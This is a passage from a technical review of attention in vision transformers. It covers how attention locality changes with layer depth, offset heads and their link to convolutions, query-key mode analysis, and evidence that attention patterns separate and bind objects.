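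In these small networks, at least, accuracy can improve considerably without local attention, which Raghu and colleagues suggest is important in early layers for good performance. CutMix alone and AutoAugment alone each raised accuracy from 48.5% to about 55%, but only the model with CutMix had a very local head. Local heads may matter more in larger models, or for tasks other than classification.

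### Adding layers during training

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues changed the order of local and global layers by making the network deeper during training. They began with 4 layers and added 4 at a time, up to 24, by copying existing layers and their weights. Each copy then trained separately from its original. The researchers compared these grown models with models that had 24 layers from the start. Both ended with the same architecture and processed the same number of images during training.

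For the DINOv3 method, the models were grown by copying layers from the middle of the network. The ordinary model had a local phase around layer 11, where mutual information was also high. In the grown models, the local phase came at layers 3 to 6, and attention distance then increased through much of the rest of the network. The two kinds of model became more alike towards the last layers. A schedule that spent more of the training at shallow depths moved the local phase even earlier, to the first few layers.

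The move had little effect on how well the models classified images. With the main schedule, the grown models reached 83.7% linear-probe accuracy, compared with 83.4% for the ordinary model, and took about 14% less computation to train.

These were ViT-L/16 models trained on ImageNet alone, as was the supervised ViT-L/16 in which Raghu and colleagues found no local heads in the lowest layers. A layer can't have a short average attention distance without local heads, so a model of this size can learn them from 1.3 million photographs. Model size and the number of images therefore can't fully explain why the supervised model lacked them. The models differed in training task, augmentation and length of training, and any of these could be responsible.

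In MAE, growing the network four layers at a time produced an attention pattern that repeated every four layers. The first layer of each group attended widely and had low mutual information. Attention was more local in the second layer and most local in the third, where mutual information peaked, and it widened again in the fourth. The peaks were therefore at layers 3, 7, 11 and so on. Because attention narrows and widens several times, neither "local to global" nor a single early dip describes this pattern.

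The four-layer cycle persisted long after the layers were copied. In a longer run of 500,000 training steps, the network reached its full depth after about 36,000 steps, and the cycle was still recognisable at the end. By then it was less regular in the later layers, and the copied weights had become less similar. An ordinary MAE model trained for just as long was most local around layers 8 and 9.

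Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tried three ways of choosing which layers to copy, and all three produced the cycle. After the shorter training runs, linear-probe accuracy for the 24-layer models was 63.6%, 61.1% and 59.6%, compared with 60.3% for the ordinary model. One of the three did slightly worse than the ordinary model, so the cycle alone doesn't explain why the other two did better.

Models can also learn to match the same outputs while ordering their local and global layers differently. In another experiment, grown students and an ordinary student learned from the same fixed DINOv3 teacher. The teacher's attention distance changed fairly smoothly with depth. In the grown students, attention repeatedly became local, near layers 6, 10, 14 and 18, while the ordinary student's attention distance varied less regularly.

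To check whether growth also changed how much each layer matters, the researchers skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the patch tokens changed in later layers. In the grown MAE and DINOv3 models, skipping the earliest layers had a larger effect than in the ordinary models, and skipping many of the later layers had a smaller effect. This suggests that some processing had moved to earlier layers. But skipping a layer removes its feed-forward step as well as its attention, so the test doesn't show that the change in attention was responsible.

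### Which parts of the order are general

In models trained to represent the whole image, the most consistent part of the order is global attention in the last layers, which supervised, CLIP, MoCo and DINO models all have. In masked reconstruction models, late layers can remain partly local, so depth alone doesn't make attention global.

Most of the larger models also have a local phase in the first half of the network, but its position varies. Walmer and colleagues found it at layers 3 to 6 of 12, or a quarter to halfway through the network. The most local layers of the ordinary 24-layer models also fall in this range, at about layer 11 in DINOv3 and layers 8 to 9 in MAE. When the network was made larger, the phase moved earlier in DINOv3 and repeated in MAE. Large supervised models trained on ImageNet alone, and small supervised models trained without CutMix, may not have a clear local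 phase.

The first layers are the hardest to predict. They had a mix of local and global heads in the models trained on 300 million images, many global heads in the six models that Walmer and colleagues compared, and the most local attention of any layer in the small CIFAR-100 model trained with all three techniques. We therefore can't tell whether a layer attends locally from its number alone, even when two models have the same architecture.

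## The patterns of local attention

A short attention distance shows that a head attends to nearby patches, but not which ones. A head in which every patch attends to its right-hand neighbour copies information from that neighbour, and its attention distance is one patch width. A head that averages over the 3×3 square around each patch blurs the neighbourhood together, but its attention distance is almost the same.

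### Aligned averages

An ordinary average over all the attention maps of a head hides these patterns, because each patch's neighbours are in a different part of the grid. Walmer and colleagues got around this by aligning the maps. For each head, they

1. ran 5,000 ImageNet photographs through the model and kept the attention map of every patch token,
2. shifted each map so that the attending patch was at the centre, and
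3. averaged the shifted maps.

This gives one picture per head, showing attention by direction and distance from the attending patch. A head that always attends to the patch immediately to the right produces a bright spot just right of the centre. If a head attends to the main object wherever it is, the shifts spread that attention over a wide area of the picture.

The pictures are most reliable near the centre because more pairs of patches are separated by each short offset than by each long one. In a 14×14 grid, 182 of the 196 patches have a right-hand neighbour, but only one has a patch 13 rows below and 13 columns to the right.

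Walmer and colleagues found four types of local head:

- Strict heads attend almost entirely to the patch itself.
- Soft heads attend to a wider neighbourhood around the patch.
- Axial heads attend to a neighbourhood stretched along the patch's row, its column or both.
- Offset heads attend to a point or small region to one side of the patch, or above or below it.

*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), a study of transformers trained on individual pixels, measures attention offset, the distance from a patch to the centre of its attention map. This measure helps to separate these types of head. The table gives the offset and the earlier measures for an invented head of each type, for a patch well inside a 14×14 grid. Distances and offsets are in patch widths.

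| Type | What the patch attends to | Distance | Entropy | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Only itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft | The 3×3 square around it, evenly | 1.07 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Axial | Itself and two patches on either side, evenly | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Offset | Its right-hand neighbour | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The soft, axial and offset heads have similar attention distances. Measuring the offset distinguishes the offset heads from the other two, but only the picture shows the direction.

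An aligned average can still mislead. If the content of the photograph determined whether a head attended to the left or to the right, and each happened half the time, the average would have two bright spots and look axial, even though no single map was symmetric.

All 20 models that Walmer and colleagues examined had offset heads, and some of the larger models had heads with a diagonal offset. In the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo models, offset heads usually appeared only in the first three to six layers. MAE and BEiT also had them in deeper layers, which is consistent with these models' shorter attention distances in those layers.

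### Telling left from right

Walmer and colleagues argue that ViTs need offset heads to detect how two features are arranged. A convolution does this automatically because its filter has separate weights for each direction and distance, as *Translution* (2025) points out, whereas attention applies the same query, key and value matrices to every patch.

Suppose a patch contains feature A, one of its neighbours in the row contains feature B, and the other is blank. A soft head that averages the three patches returns (A + B + blank)/3 whichever side B is on. Its output can show that B is near A, but not which side B is on. An offset head that reads from the right returns B when B is on the right and blank when B is on the left. The patch's residual stream already holds A, so the feed-forward step can combine A with the offset head's output to detect "A with B on its right".

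Adding position embeddings to the tokens doesn't solve the soft head's problem by itself. The average then also includes the three positions, but it stays the same when B and the blank patch swap places. The averages for the two arrangements differ only if an earlier nonlinear step has already combined content with position, for example into a feature for "B in column 6".

### How heads can reproduce a convolution

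A set of offset heads can do everything that a convolutional layer does. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved this about a year before the ViT appeared. Their proof treats individual pixels as tokens. At pixel q, a convolution computes

Σ_Δ X(q + Δ) W_Δ + b

where X(q + Δ) is the vector of the pixel at shift Δ from q, W_Δ is the filter's matrix for that shift, and b is a constant. An attention layer computes

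Σₕ (Σₖ aₕ(q, k) X(k)) Wₕ + b

where aₕ(q, k) is the weight that pixel q gives to pixel k in head h, and Wₕ combines the head's value matrix with the matrix that writes out its result. If each head puts all its attention on one shift, the inner sum is just the vector of the pixel at that shift. Setting Wₕ to the filter's matrix for the same shift makes the two formulas identical.

A filter that subtracts the left neighbour from the right one gives a large result at a vertical edge. It needs only two attention heads, one for the right neighbour and one for the left, with the left head's sign reversed.

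To make a head attend to a single shift Δ = (Δ₁, Δ₂), Cordonnier and colleagues use a score that depends only on the shift δ = (δ₁, δ₂) from the attending pixel to the attended one:

score = v · r, with v = −α(1, −2Δ₁, −2Δ₂) and r = (δ₁² + δ₂², δ₁, δ₂)

Multiplying this out gives −α‖δ − Δ‖² plus a constant, which the softmax cancels. The score is therefore highest at δ = Δ and falls with the square of the distance from there. The number α controls how sharply it falls.

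A head that should attend one pixel to the right has Δ = (0, 1), which is zero rows down and one column across. With α = 1, v is (−1, 0, 2). The target pixel has r = (1, 0, 1), so its score is −1 + 0 + 2 = 1. The table gives the scores of some other pixels and the resulting weights when the attending pixel is far from the border. The weights add up to less than one because pixels not listed receive the rest.

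| Attended pixel | δ | r | Score (α = 1) | Weight (α = 1) | Weight (α = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One to the right | (0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.318 | 0.974 |
| Itself | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.117 | 0.007 |
| Two to the right | (0, 2) | (4, 0, 2) | 0 | 0.117 | 0.007 |
| One right, one down | (1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.117 | 0.007 |
| One to the left | (0, −1) | (1, 0, −1) | −3 | 0.006 | 0.000 |

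With α = 1, the head attends to a blurred region centred one pixel to the right, and with α = 5, almost entirely to that pixel. Cordonnier and colleagues suggest α = 46 for 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves a weight of about 10⁻²⁰ on each adjacent pixel, too little to affect the output.

The construction has several conditions:

- A filter K pixels wide and K pixels high needs K² heads, so a 3×3 filter needs nine.
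- The scores must depend on the shift between pixels, with at least three numbers to describe each shift, and must ignore content.
- Each head's output must be at least as wide as the convolution's. Narrower heads guarantee only as many output channels as one head has.
- The image needs a border of zeros, so that pixels at the edge have something to attend to.

Cordonnier and colleagues also prove that the heads don't each have to attend to a single pixel, as long as weighted sums of their maps can produce the single-pixel maps. For instance, if one head attends evenly to a pixel and its right-hand neighbour, and another attends only to the pixel itself, then twice the first map minus the second leaves only the neighbour. But sums of symmetric maps are always symmetric, so strict and soft heads alone can't reproduce a filter that distinguishes left from right.

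### From the construction to real models

ViT-B/16 has 12 heads per layer, enough for a 3×3 filter over patches. But each head outputs only 64 numbers, so the theorem guarantees only 64 of the 768 output channels. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) extends the proof to filters that act on the pixels inside the patches. A filter K pixels wide over patches P pixels wide requires (2⌈(K − 1)/2P⌉ + 1)² heads, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 16-pixel patches, nine heads are enough for any filter up to 33 pixels wide.

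The original ViT also has no scores based on shifts, since it adds position embeddings only once, at the input. A head can compute equivalent scores from absolute positions, however. For an attending patch in column q and an attended patch in column k,

−(k − q − Δ)² = 2k(q + Δ) − k² − (q + Δ)²

The last term is the same for every attended patch, so the softmax cancels it. The rest is the dot product of a query (q + Δ, 1) and a key (2k, −k²), each of which depends on only one patch's column. Rows work the same way.

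Trained models do carry information about position. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied four ViT-B models with absolute embeddings. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which splits a token's vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. About 20 of the 3,840 features encoded position, and most of these responded to a band of one or two rows or columns. Exchanging these features between patches lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points. Many newer models instead rotate queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on row and column, so position affects the attention scores only through the shift between patches. This is closer to what the construction assumes, although the formula is different.

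Cordonnier and colleagues proved that heads can imitate a convolution, then tested whether they learn to. They trained networks with six attention layers of nine heads each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In one network, which used the attention scores from their proof, the heads started at random shifts and spread out into a grid around the attending pixel. Heads in the first two layers stayed close to that pixel, while some in deeper layers moved farther away. This network reached 93.8% accuracy, the same as a ResNet with 18 layers. But its scores could not depend on content, so its heads could learn only fixed patterns.

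The better evidence comes from a network that could use both content and position and learned its own encoding of shifts. Some heads in its second and third layers still attended to single pixels at a fixed shift, whatever the image. This is an earlier observation, in a smaller model, of the offset heads that Walmer and colleagues believed they were the first to draw attention to.

### Are offset heads necessary?

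Walmer and colleagues found offset heads in all twenty of their models, which were trained with six different methods. This is good evidence that training reliably produces offset heads. They also infer that the heads are "fundamentally necessary" for ViTs, but they neither removed the heads nor trained a model that couldn't form them, so their results don't show what a ViT would lose without them.

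A ViT can also learn to tell left from right in another way. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained small models to match captions such as "17 is on the left of 19" with one-dimensional images ten pixels long, in which numbers stood for objects. They analysed a version with a single layer of four heads and no feed-forward step. In one head, the CLS token gave most of its attention to the object on the right, and in the others it favoured the one on the left. These preferences came from a part of the attention score that changed steadily from one end of the image to the other. When the researchers removed this part from all four heads, the model still recognised the two objects but not their order, and its accuracy on new pairs fell to about 50%.

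Attention in this model was asymmetric, as Walmer and colleagues' argument requires. But it had no fixed offset from the attending token, because the CLS token has no position in the image. The same mechanism appeared with 4×4 images. Yamamoto and colleagues do not settle whether large models trained on photographs also use it.

In the small CIFAR-100 models trained without CutMix, even the shortest attention distance was about twice the distance to a neighbouring patch, so these models seem to have had no heads that consistently attended to an adjacent patch. Yet the best of them was slightly more accurate than two of the four models trained with CutMix. So a ViT can classify images to some extent without such heads, although better models, or tasks that depend more on spatial arrangement, may still need them.

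A pruning experiment by Cordonnier and colleagues suggests that a complete convolution isn't necessary either. In a variant of their network, they removed 15 of the 54 heads, which attended either to very thin stripes or evenly to all pixels. This left five of the six layers with too few heads for a general 3×3 filter, but accuracy recovered after some further training. The remaining heads could still attend at an offset, so we can learn little from this result about whether the network needs offset heads.

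Even if offset heads aren't necessary, a model may benefit from not having to learn them. Walmer and colleagues suggest adding a form of attention with built-in direction. *ConViT* (2021) had already used Cordonnier and colleagues' construction to initialize some attention layers as convolutions, which training could then change. *LookHere* (2024) gives eight of the 12 heads in each ViT-B layer a limited field of view in a fixed direction and lets the other four attend anywhere.

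### Fixed and content-dependent patterns

Offset heads can attend in the same way whatever the photograph shows. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) investigated how common such fixed patterns are. The researchers ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through a supervised ViT with 12 layers of 12 heads, and kept only the strongest 1% of the weights between patches in each attention matrix. They then used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, to turn each matrix into a short code. When they plotted the codes, a head with a fixed pattern formed a tight cluster because its code was similar for every photograph, while the codes of heads whose attention depended on the content were scattered.

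The attention matrix has a row for each attending patch and a column for each attended one. Li and colleagues describe 13 patterns in it, all built from four basic shapes:

- Diagonal: each patch attends to itself or to a patch at a fixed shift.
- Horizontal: each patch attends to several patches in its own row of the image.
- Vertical: many patches attend to the same few patches, such as a cat's face.
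- Block: the patches of a region attend to one another, such as those of the cat's face and body.

Diagonal and horizontal patterns were usually independent of the content and common in lower layers, while vertical and block patterns depended on the content and were common in higher layers. Li and colleagues found the same trend in three other supervised ViTs. The trend may be weaker in MAE and BEiT, where offset heads also occur in deeper layers.

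In the second layer, one head attended to the patch on the right, one to the patch below, one to the patch on the left and one to the patch above. Four heads in the third layer repeated these directions. At the edge of the image, where there was no patch in a head's direction, patches attended to the CLS token instead, since their attention weights still had to add up to one.

The repetition makes individual offset heads partly replaceable. Removing the second-layer head that reads from above changed that layer's output considerably but hardly affected the final predictions. Li and colleagues attribute the small effect on predictions to later heads with a similar function, such as a third-layer head that also reads from above. They removed only one head at a time, so the model may still depend on these heads as a group.

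A strict head in the first layer was among the most important heads for the model's predictions. When Li and colleagues removed it, a photograph of a macaw no longer had "macaw" among its five most likely categories. Although the residual stream already carries each patch's own information forward, a strict head doesn't merely duplicate it, because the head's value matrix transforms the patch's vector before the head adds it back.

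Local heads in successive layers can also pass information over long distances. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026), a study of video transformers, compares models that keep only the half of their heads that attend over the shortest spatial distances with models that keep only the half that attend over the longest. A change at one position affected distant positions more strongly with the long-distance heads in early layers, but more strongly with the short-distance heads in deeper layers.

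### Early heads that respond to edges and textures

Some early heads do depend on the content, but on simple features of it. Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, treated each attention map in DINOv2 as a network of patches linked by their attention weights. They computed three eigenvectors of the network's Laplacian, a matrix describing how the patches are connected, and displayed them as red, green and blue, so that strongly linked patches tend to get similar colours. In a ViT-B, some heads in the second and fourth layers picked out edges and textures, while deeper heads picked out whole objects or their parts, such as parts of a dog's body.

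These early heads, which Książek and colleagues call "convolutional", can't be the same as the fixed-offset heads in Cordonnier and colleagues' proof. A fixed-offset head links patches in the same way for every photograph, so its colours could not follow the edges in a particular one. The researchers also judged the heads' roles from example pictures, so the evidence is qualitative. In a separate comparison of CLS attention over 50,000 photographs, one head in the last layer resembled heads in much earlier layers, so depth doesn't fully determine a head's behaviour.

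*I Walk the Line* (2026) scores attention heads by how differently they respond to patches that continue a contour and patches that don't. In models trained on ImageNet labels, the sensitive heads were concentrated in the second and third layers, while in DINOv2 and MAE they extended to about the fifth or sixth. Untrained models showed no such sensitivity beyond the first layer, so the heads in later layers must have acquired it through training.

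## What attention selects: similar patches, context and objects

Attention distance and aligned averages show where a head reads relative to the attending patch, but not what the patches there contain. A patch on a zebra's flank could attend to similar stripes, the zebra's head, a second zebra or the grass, all at about the same distance.

A common view is that attention groups patches that look alike. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention*, tested whether attention in ViTs has effects like those of human visual attention, using pictures in which one object differs from a group of similar ones. The attention layers' outputs tended to group the similar objects instead of making the odd one stand out. These outputs depend on the features as well as the attention weights. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting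 Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, examined the weights themselves and found that similarity matters mainly in the early layers.

### Splitting the query–key matrix into modes

Write xᵢ for the vector of patch i, and W_Q and W_K for the matrices that produce a head's queries and keys. Before scaling, the score that patch i gives to patch j is

qᵢ · kⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

The score depends on the two matrices only through their product. Pan and colleagues apply the singular value decomposition to this product, which rewrites the score as a sum:

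qᵢ · kⱼ = Σₙ (xᵢ · uₙ) σₙ (vₙ · xⱼ)

Each term, called a mode, has a direction uₙ for the attending patch, a direction vₙ for the attended patch and a strength σₙ, which is never negative. A mode raises the score when the attending patch contains uₙ and the attended patch contains vₙ. Each head of ViT-B/16 has at most 64 modes, because its queries and keys each have 64 numbers.

Suppose a token has only three numbers, which measure fur, eyes and grass. A patch on a dog's cheek is (1, 0, 0), a patch with the dog's eye is (1, 1, 0) and a patch of lawn is (0, 0, 1). The head has two modes:

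| Mode | u (attending patch) | v (attended patch) | Strength σ | Cosine of u and v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur to eyes | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Grass to grass | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The cheek's score for the eye patch is 1 × 3 × 1 = 3, and its scores for itself and the lawn are 0. After division by √2 and the softmax, the cheek gives 81% of its attention to the eye patch. The lawn gives 50% to itself and 25% each to the eye and the cheek.

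The cosine between u and v measures how similar the two directions are. If it is 1, patches with a feature attend to patches with the same feature. Pan and colleagues average the cosines of a head's modes, weighted by strength, which gives (3 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.25 in the example. If both directions of the strong mode represented fur, the average would be 1, and the cheek would attend equally to itself and to the eye patch, which also has fur.

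Comparing W_Q with W_K directly would not work, because both matrices can change without changing any of the scores. For example, doubling every query and halving every key leaves the scores the same. The singular vectors stay the same under all such changes.

Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions have a cosine close to 0, so an average near 0 is better evidence that similarity has little overall influence than that a head favours dissimilar patches. Pan and colleagues interpret a low average as attention to dissimilar patches, but a negative average is stronger evidence of that preference.

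The method also leaves out biases, the constant vectors that many ViTs add to their queries and keys. A query bias can raise the scores of certain patches no matter which patch is attending, and the modes don't capture that effect.

### Similar patches early, context later

Pan and colleagues computed the average cosine for each layer of ViTs from six families: the original supervised ViT, DeiT, CLIP, DINO, SimMIM and I-JEPA, which learns to predict the features of hidden regions. The average was high in early layers and tended to fall with depth, reaching 0 in the middle layers of some models.

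In several models it rose again in the last few layers. These were DINO, SimMIM, the largest ViTs and the DeiT models, which in this study had learned partly from a teacher network. Pan and colleagues suggest that the last layers follow the training task most closely. Reconstructing hidden patches requires neighbouring tokens to be consistent, while classification benefits from gathering different kinds of evidence. Two comparisons support this explanation:

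- After fine-tuning on ImageNet labels, SimMIM no longer had the late rise.
- I-JEPA's main network had no late rise, but the cosines were high throughout the separate transformer that makes its predictions.

In most transformers, even two randomly chosen tokens have somewhat similar vectors. When Pan and colleagues used this similarity as a baseline, the trend with depth remained, but attention was less biased towards similar patches than the raw cosine similarities suggest.

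They also measured attention maps directly in 16 models, using 2,001 pictures from the odd-one-out dataset that Mehrani and Tsotsos had used. For each picture, they took one patch on the odd object and one on the similar objects. They then added up each patch's attention to its own kind of object, to the other kind and to the background. In most models, attention to the same kind dominated in early layers, and the shares of the background and the other kind grew with depth. SimMIM was again an exception until it was fine-tuned.

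This experiment alone can't show that late heads favor context over other content. The background covers much of a typical picture, so a head that attends evenly to everything gives it a large share. Attention distance also increases in the late layers of most of these models, and wider attention would raise the background's share whatever the patches contained. The cosines don't have this problem because they are computed from the weights and don't depend on area.

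The modes also show which kinds of content a head connects. For each mode in a DINO model, Pan and colleagues found the ImageNet photographs that produced the highest scores. In early layers, the two directions usually matched colours, textures or positions. Deeper layers had more varied pairs:

- In layer 6, an animal's face attended to its eyes, nose and mouth.
- In layer 7, the lower part of a car attended to its upper part and wheels.
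- In layer 8, a fish or other object in someone's hand attended to the person.
- In layer 10, the background attended to food.

The researchers suggest that such attention adds context, so the fish's tokens could come to include the fact that someone is holding it. The examples are the most extreme photographs for each mode, so they don't show how the head behaves on an ordinary one. The researchers also ran a broader check on ADE20K, a dataset with an outline for every object. The two directions of a mode highlighted the same object more often in early layers than in late ones, although the models differed considerably.

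*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) repeats the analysis on a supervised ViT-B/16 and on DINOv2. The directions were again similar in early layers and nearly unrelated in deep ones. The supervised model had some negative cosines, which means that some of its modes connect patches with opposite features. The cosines in DINOv2 stayed closer to 0.

The same study separates the effect of content on the scores from that of position. It averages the token at each place in the grid over 5,000 photographs and treats this average as the effect of position. It treats a token's difference from the average as content. Some content still counts as position, because sky, for example, is usually at the top of a photograph. In both models, most of the query–key interaction involved content, matched with either content or position. The match between content and position was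 stronger in DINOv2 than in the supervised model at every layer.

The grouping view therefore describes early layers well, but in the late layers of classifiers, patches attend to much that doesn't resemble them. The outputs of these late layers could still look grouped, because similar patches have similar queries and so collect similar information, wherever it comes from.

### Attention maps that outline objects

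Caron, Touvron and colleagues introduced DINO in 2021 and showed that CLS attention in its last layer tends to cover the main object in a photograph, although the model was trained without labels or outlines. Attention maps from supervised models outlined objects much less well. Several later methods use DINO's maps or features to segment images without supervision.

Walmer and colleagues measured this property in every layer of their six ViT-B/16 models. For each head, they kept the most attended patches that together received 60% of the CLS token's attention. They compared this region with a human-drawn outline of the object from the PartImageNet dataset. The score is the intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if an object covers 50 patches, the attended region covers 40 and they share 30, the score is 30/60 =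 0.5. If a head attended evenly to all 196 patches and the patches to keep were chosen at random, it would score about 0.22 for the same object.

The overlap for the best head in each layer levelled off at around layers 3 to 6 in all six models. In the supervised and CLIP models, it then fell clearly around the middle of the network, where the repeating patterns described earlier replaced attention to the object. MoCo, MAE and BEiT reached scores comparable to DINO's, so object-shaped attention is not unique to DINO. Averaging the attention maps of the patch tokens worked about as well as using the CLS token. With these averaged maps, CLIP's overlap increased greatly in the final layer.

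The average attention distance of these models is also shortest in layers 3 to 6. A layer can therefore have mostly local heads and still contain one whose CLS attention covers the main object.

A high score for the best head is weak evidence about the other 11 heads in the layer. Photographers also tend to centre the main object, so a head that always attended to the middle of the image would overlap with many object outlines. The scores measure how well attention separates an object from its background, not whether the model can tell two objects apart.

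### Same-object information in the features

A model needs information about pairs of patches to recognise that a zebra's head and leg belong together. Psychologists call the grouping of features into objects "binding". In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether you can tell from two patches' vectors in the residual stream that the patches belong to the same object. Their main results concern these vectors rather than attention. This is a different team from the one that catalogued diagonal and block patterns.

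They trained probes on pairs of patches from ADE20K while leaving the ViT unchanged. The best probe computes

P(same object) = sigmoid(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b)

where x and y are the vectors of the two patches, the sigmoid turns the score into a probability, and W₂ equals W₁ except that some rows have the opposite sign. Like an attention score, this is a product of the two vectors. A linear probe, which scores each patch separately and adds the results, did much worse. The reason is easy to see with a single feature that is +1 on one car and −1 on another. Two patches of the same car add up to +2 or −2 and patches of different cars to 0, so no single threshold on the sum separates the two cases. The products are +1 and −1, which are easy to separate.

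Most pairs come from different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The table gives the results for each model's best layer and that layer's depth, from 0 (first layer) to 1 (last).

| Model | Accuracy | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2 Base | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2 Large | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2 Giant | 88.8% | 0.77 |
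| Supervised Large | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP Large | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE Large | 76.3% | 0.13 |

The low score for MAE suggests that the architecture alone doesn't produce this information and that the training task matters.

Li and colleagues also tested DINOv2 on an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers, the probe linked patches with similar surfaces, such as the red surfaces of a car and the boat. In the middle layers, it linked patches of the same object, and in later layers it increasingly grouped all the cars together. Information about individual objects seemed to give way to information about categories, though this result comes from a single image.

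In another test with four identical cars, the differences between the tokens of corresponding patches formed a separate cluster for each car. Li and colleagues interpret the clusters as object identities. But the cars were in different places, so the clusters could partly encode location.

In the middle layers, the probe's scores correlated only weakly with the attention weights, at 0.16 in one case and 0.20 in another, which accounts for at most 4% of the variation. Nearby patches often belong to the same object and often attend to each other, so distance alone might explain some of this correlation.

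Changing the features had clearer effects. At layer 18 of DINOv2 Large, Li and colleagues took the part of each token that the probe used and shuffled it among the patches of an image. The score for segmenting individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Replacing that part with its average over the true object raised the score to 37.0%. Shuffling also increased the model's training loss. The affected part may hold information besides object membership, and Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance.

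Random pairs from the same object are usually close together, which makes a high accuracy hard to interpret. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained similar probes and measured how their answers depended on the distance d between two patches of the same object. The probability that the probe linked them followed

P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

For DINOv3 on the COCO dataset, it fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. The length λ was about 5.5 patches and the floor c about 0.43. The probe was trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so 0.44 means that at long range it leaned slightly towards "different" even for patches of one object. Distance still had this effect within a fixed range of object sizes, and CLIP gave a similar curve.

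Singal also found that the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same category than two of different categories. The gap was only 5 to 6 points for a simple comparison of feature similarity. The probes therefore detect a mixture of nearness, category and membership of a particular object.

### Telling individuals apart through attention

Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, designed a test in which neither distance nor category shows whether two patches belong to the same object. A positive pair is two patches of one object, such as a zebra, and a negative pair is one patch from that zebra and one from another zebra in the same photograph. The test contains equal numbers of positive and negative pairs at every offset, such as three rows down and one column across. The score is the AUC, the probability that a random positive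 pair ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Before the offsets were matched, distance alone gave an AUC of 0.79 on same-category pairs from COCO, and matching reduced this to chance.

Sabri and colleagues compared pairs of patches in eight unchanged ViT-B models using quantities the models already compute, without training a probe. They compared one group of quantities, which they call routing (query similarity, key similarity, query–key scores and attention weights), with the similarity of values and of vectors in the residual stream. They used 102 photographs from another dataset, Pascal VOC, to choose the best layer for each quantity and, except for the residual stream, the best head. They then tested these choices on new photographs.

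Across the models and two test sets, the best routing scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.81, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the residual stream. The table shows the results on 1,414 COCO photographs, with each model's routing measure and head chosen beforehand. SigLIP, like CLIP, is trained on captioned images.

| Model | Layer of chosen routing head (of 12) | Routing | Values | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
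| DINO | 7 | 0.623 | 0.588 | 0.586 |
| DINOv2 | 10 | 0.738 | 0.616 | 0.565 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 11 | 0.730 | 0.589 | 0.565 |
| DINOv3 | 10 | 0.765 | 0.606 | 0.602 |
| MAE | 12 | 0.765 | 0.659 | 0.610 |
| CLIP | 9 | 0.746 | 0.631 | 0.611 |
| SigLIP | 9 | 0.702 | 0.584 | 0.562 |
| Supervised | 11 | 0.609 | 0.592 | 0.594 |

Routing did better in every model, but only slightly in DINO and the supervised model. In DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE, the strongest heads were in the last layers. The ability was concentrated in a few heads, except in the supervised model, where no head was much better than the rest. At the same heads, values were better than routing at showing an object's category. A head could thus distinguish two zebras by where their patches attended, although the values it read there mostly encoded the category "zebra".

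Queries, keys and values are all computed from the same residual stream, so the stream must also contain the information about individual objects. This information is hard to detect by comparing whole vectors, because their similarity also depends on many other features. A trained probe or an attention head's matrices can pick out the relevant directions.

MAE scored lowest on Li and colleagues' probe but is among the highest here, and the choice of pairs probably explains much of the difference. When Sabri and colleagues reconstructed the earlier test, only 1% of its pairs came from two objects of the same category. With pairs chosen this way from their VOC photographs, knowing only whether two patches had the same category gave an AUC of 0.948. A model whose features encode category poorly would do badly on such a test even if it could tell two zebras apart.

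### Attention addresses

Two patches of the same object don't have to attend to each other for a head to treat them alike. Sabri and colleagues found that comparing their complete attention maps usually worked better than checking whether they attended to one another. Patches of one zebra tended to read from a common region, and patches of the other zebra from a different one. The researchers call the average position that a patch attends to its attention address:

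μᵢ = Σⱼ Ãᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the row and column of patch j, and Ãᵢⱼ are the renormalised attention weights. Unlike attention distance, the address gives the average grid position that a patch attends to.

In the chosen DINOv2 head, addresses distinguished individuals with an AUC of 0.870 on VOC. Replacing the real attention maps with artificial ones that depended only on distance and had the same average reach lowered the AUC to 0.518, so local attention alone doesn't explain the result. The addresses also worked for parts that look different, such as a head and a torso. In 215 photographs of several people, they predicted whether such parts belonged to the same person with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for the residual stream.

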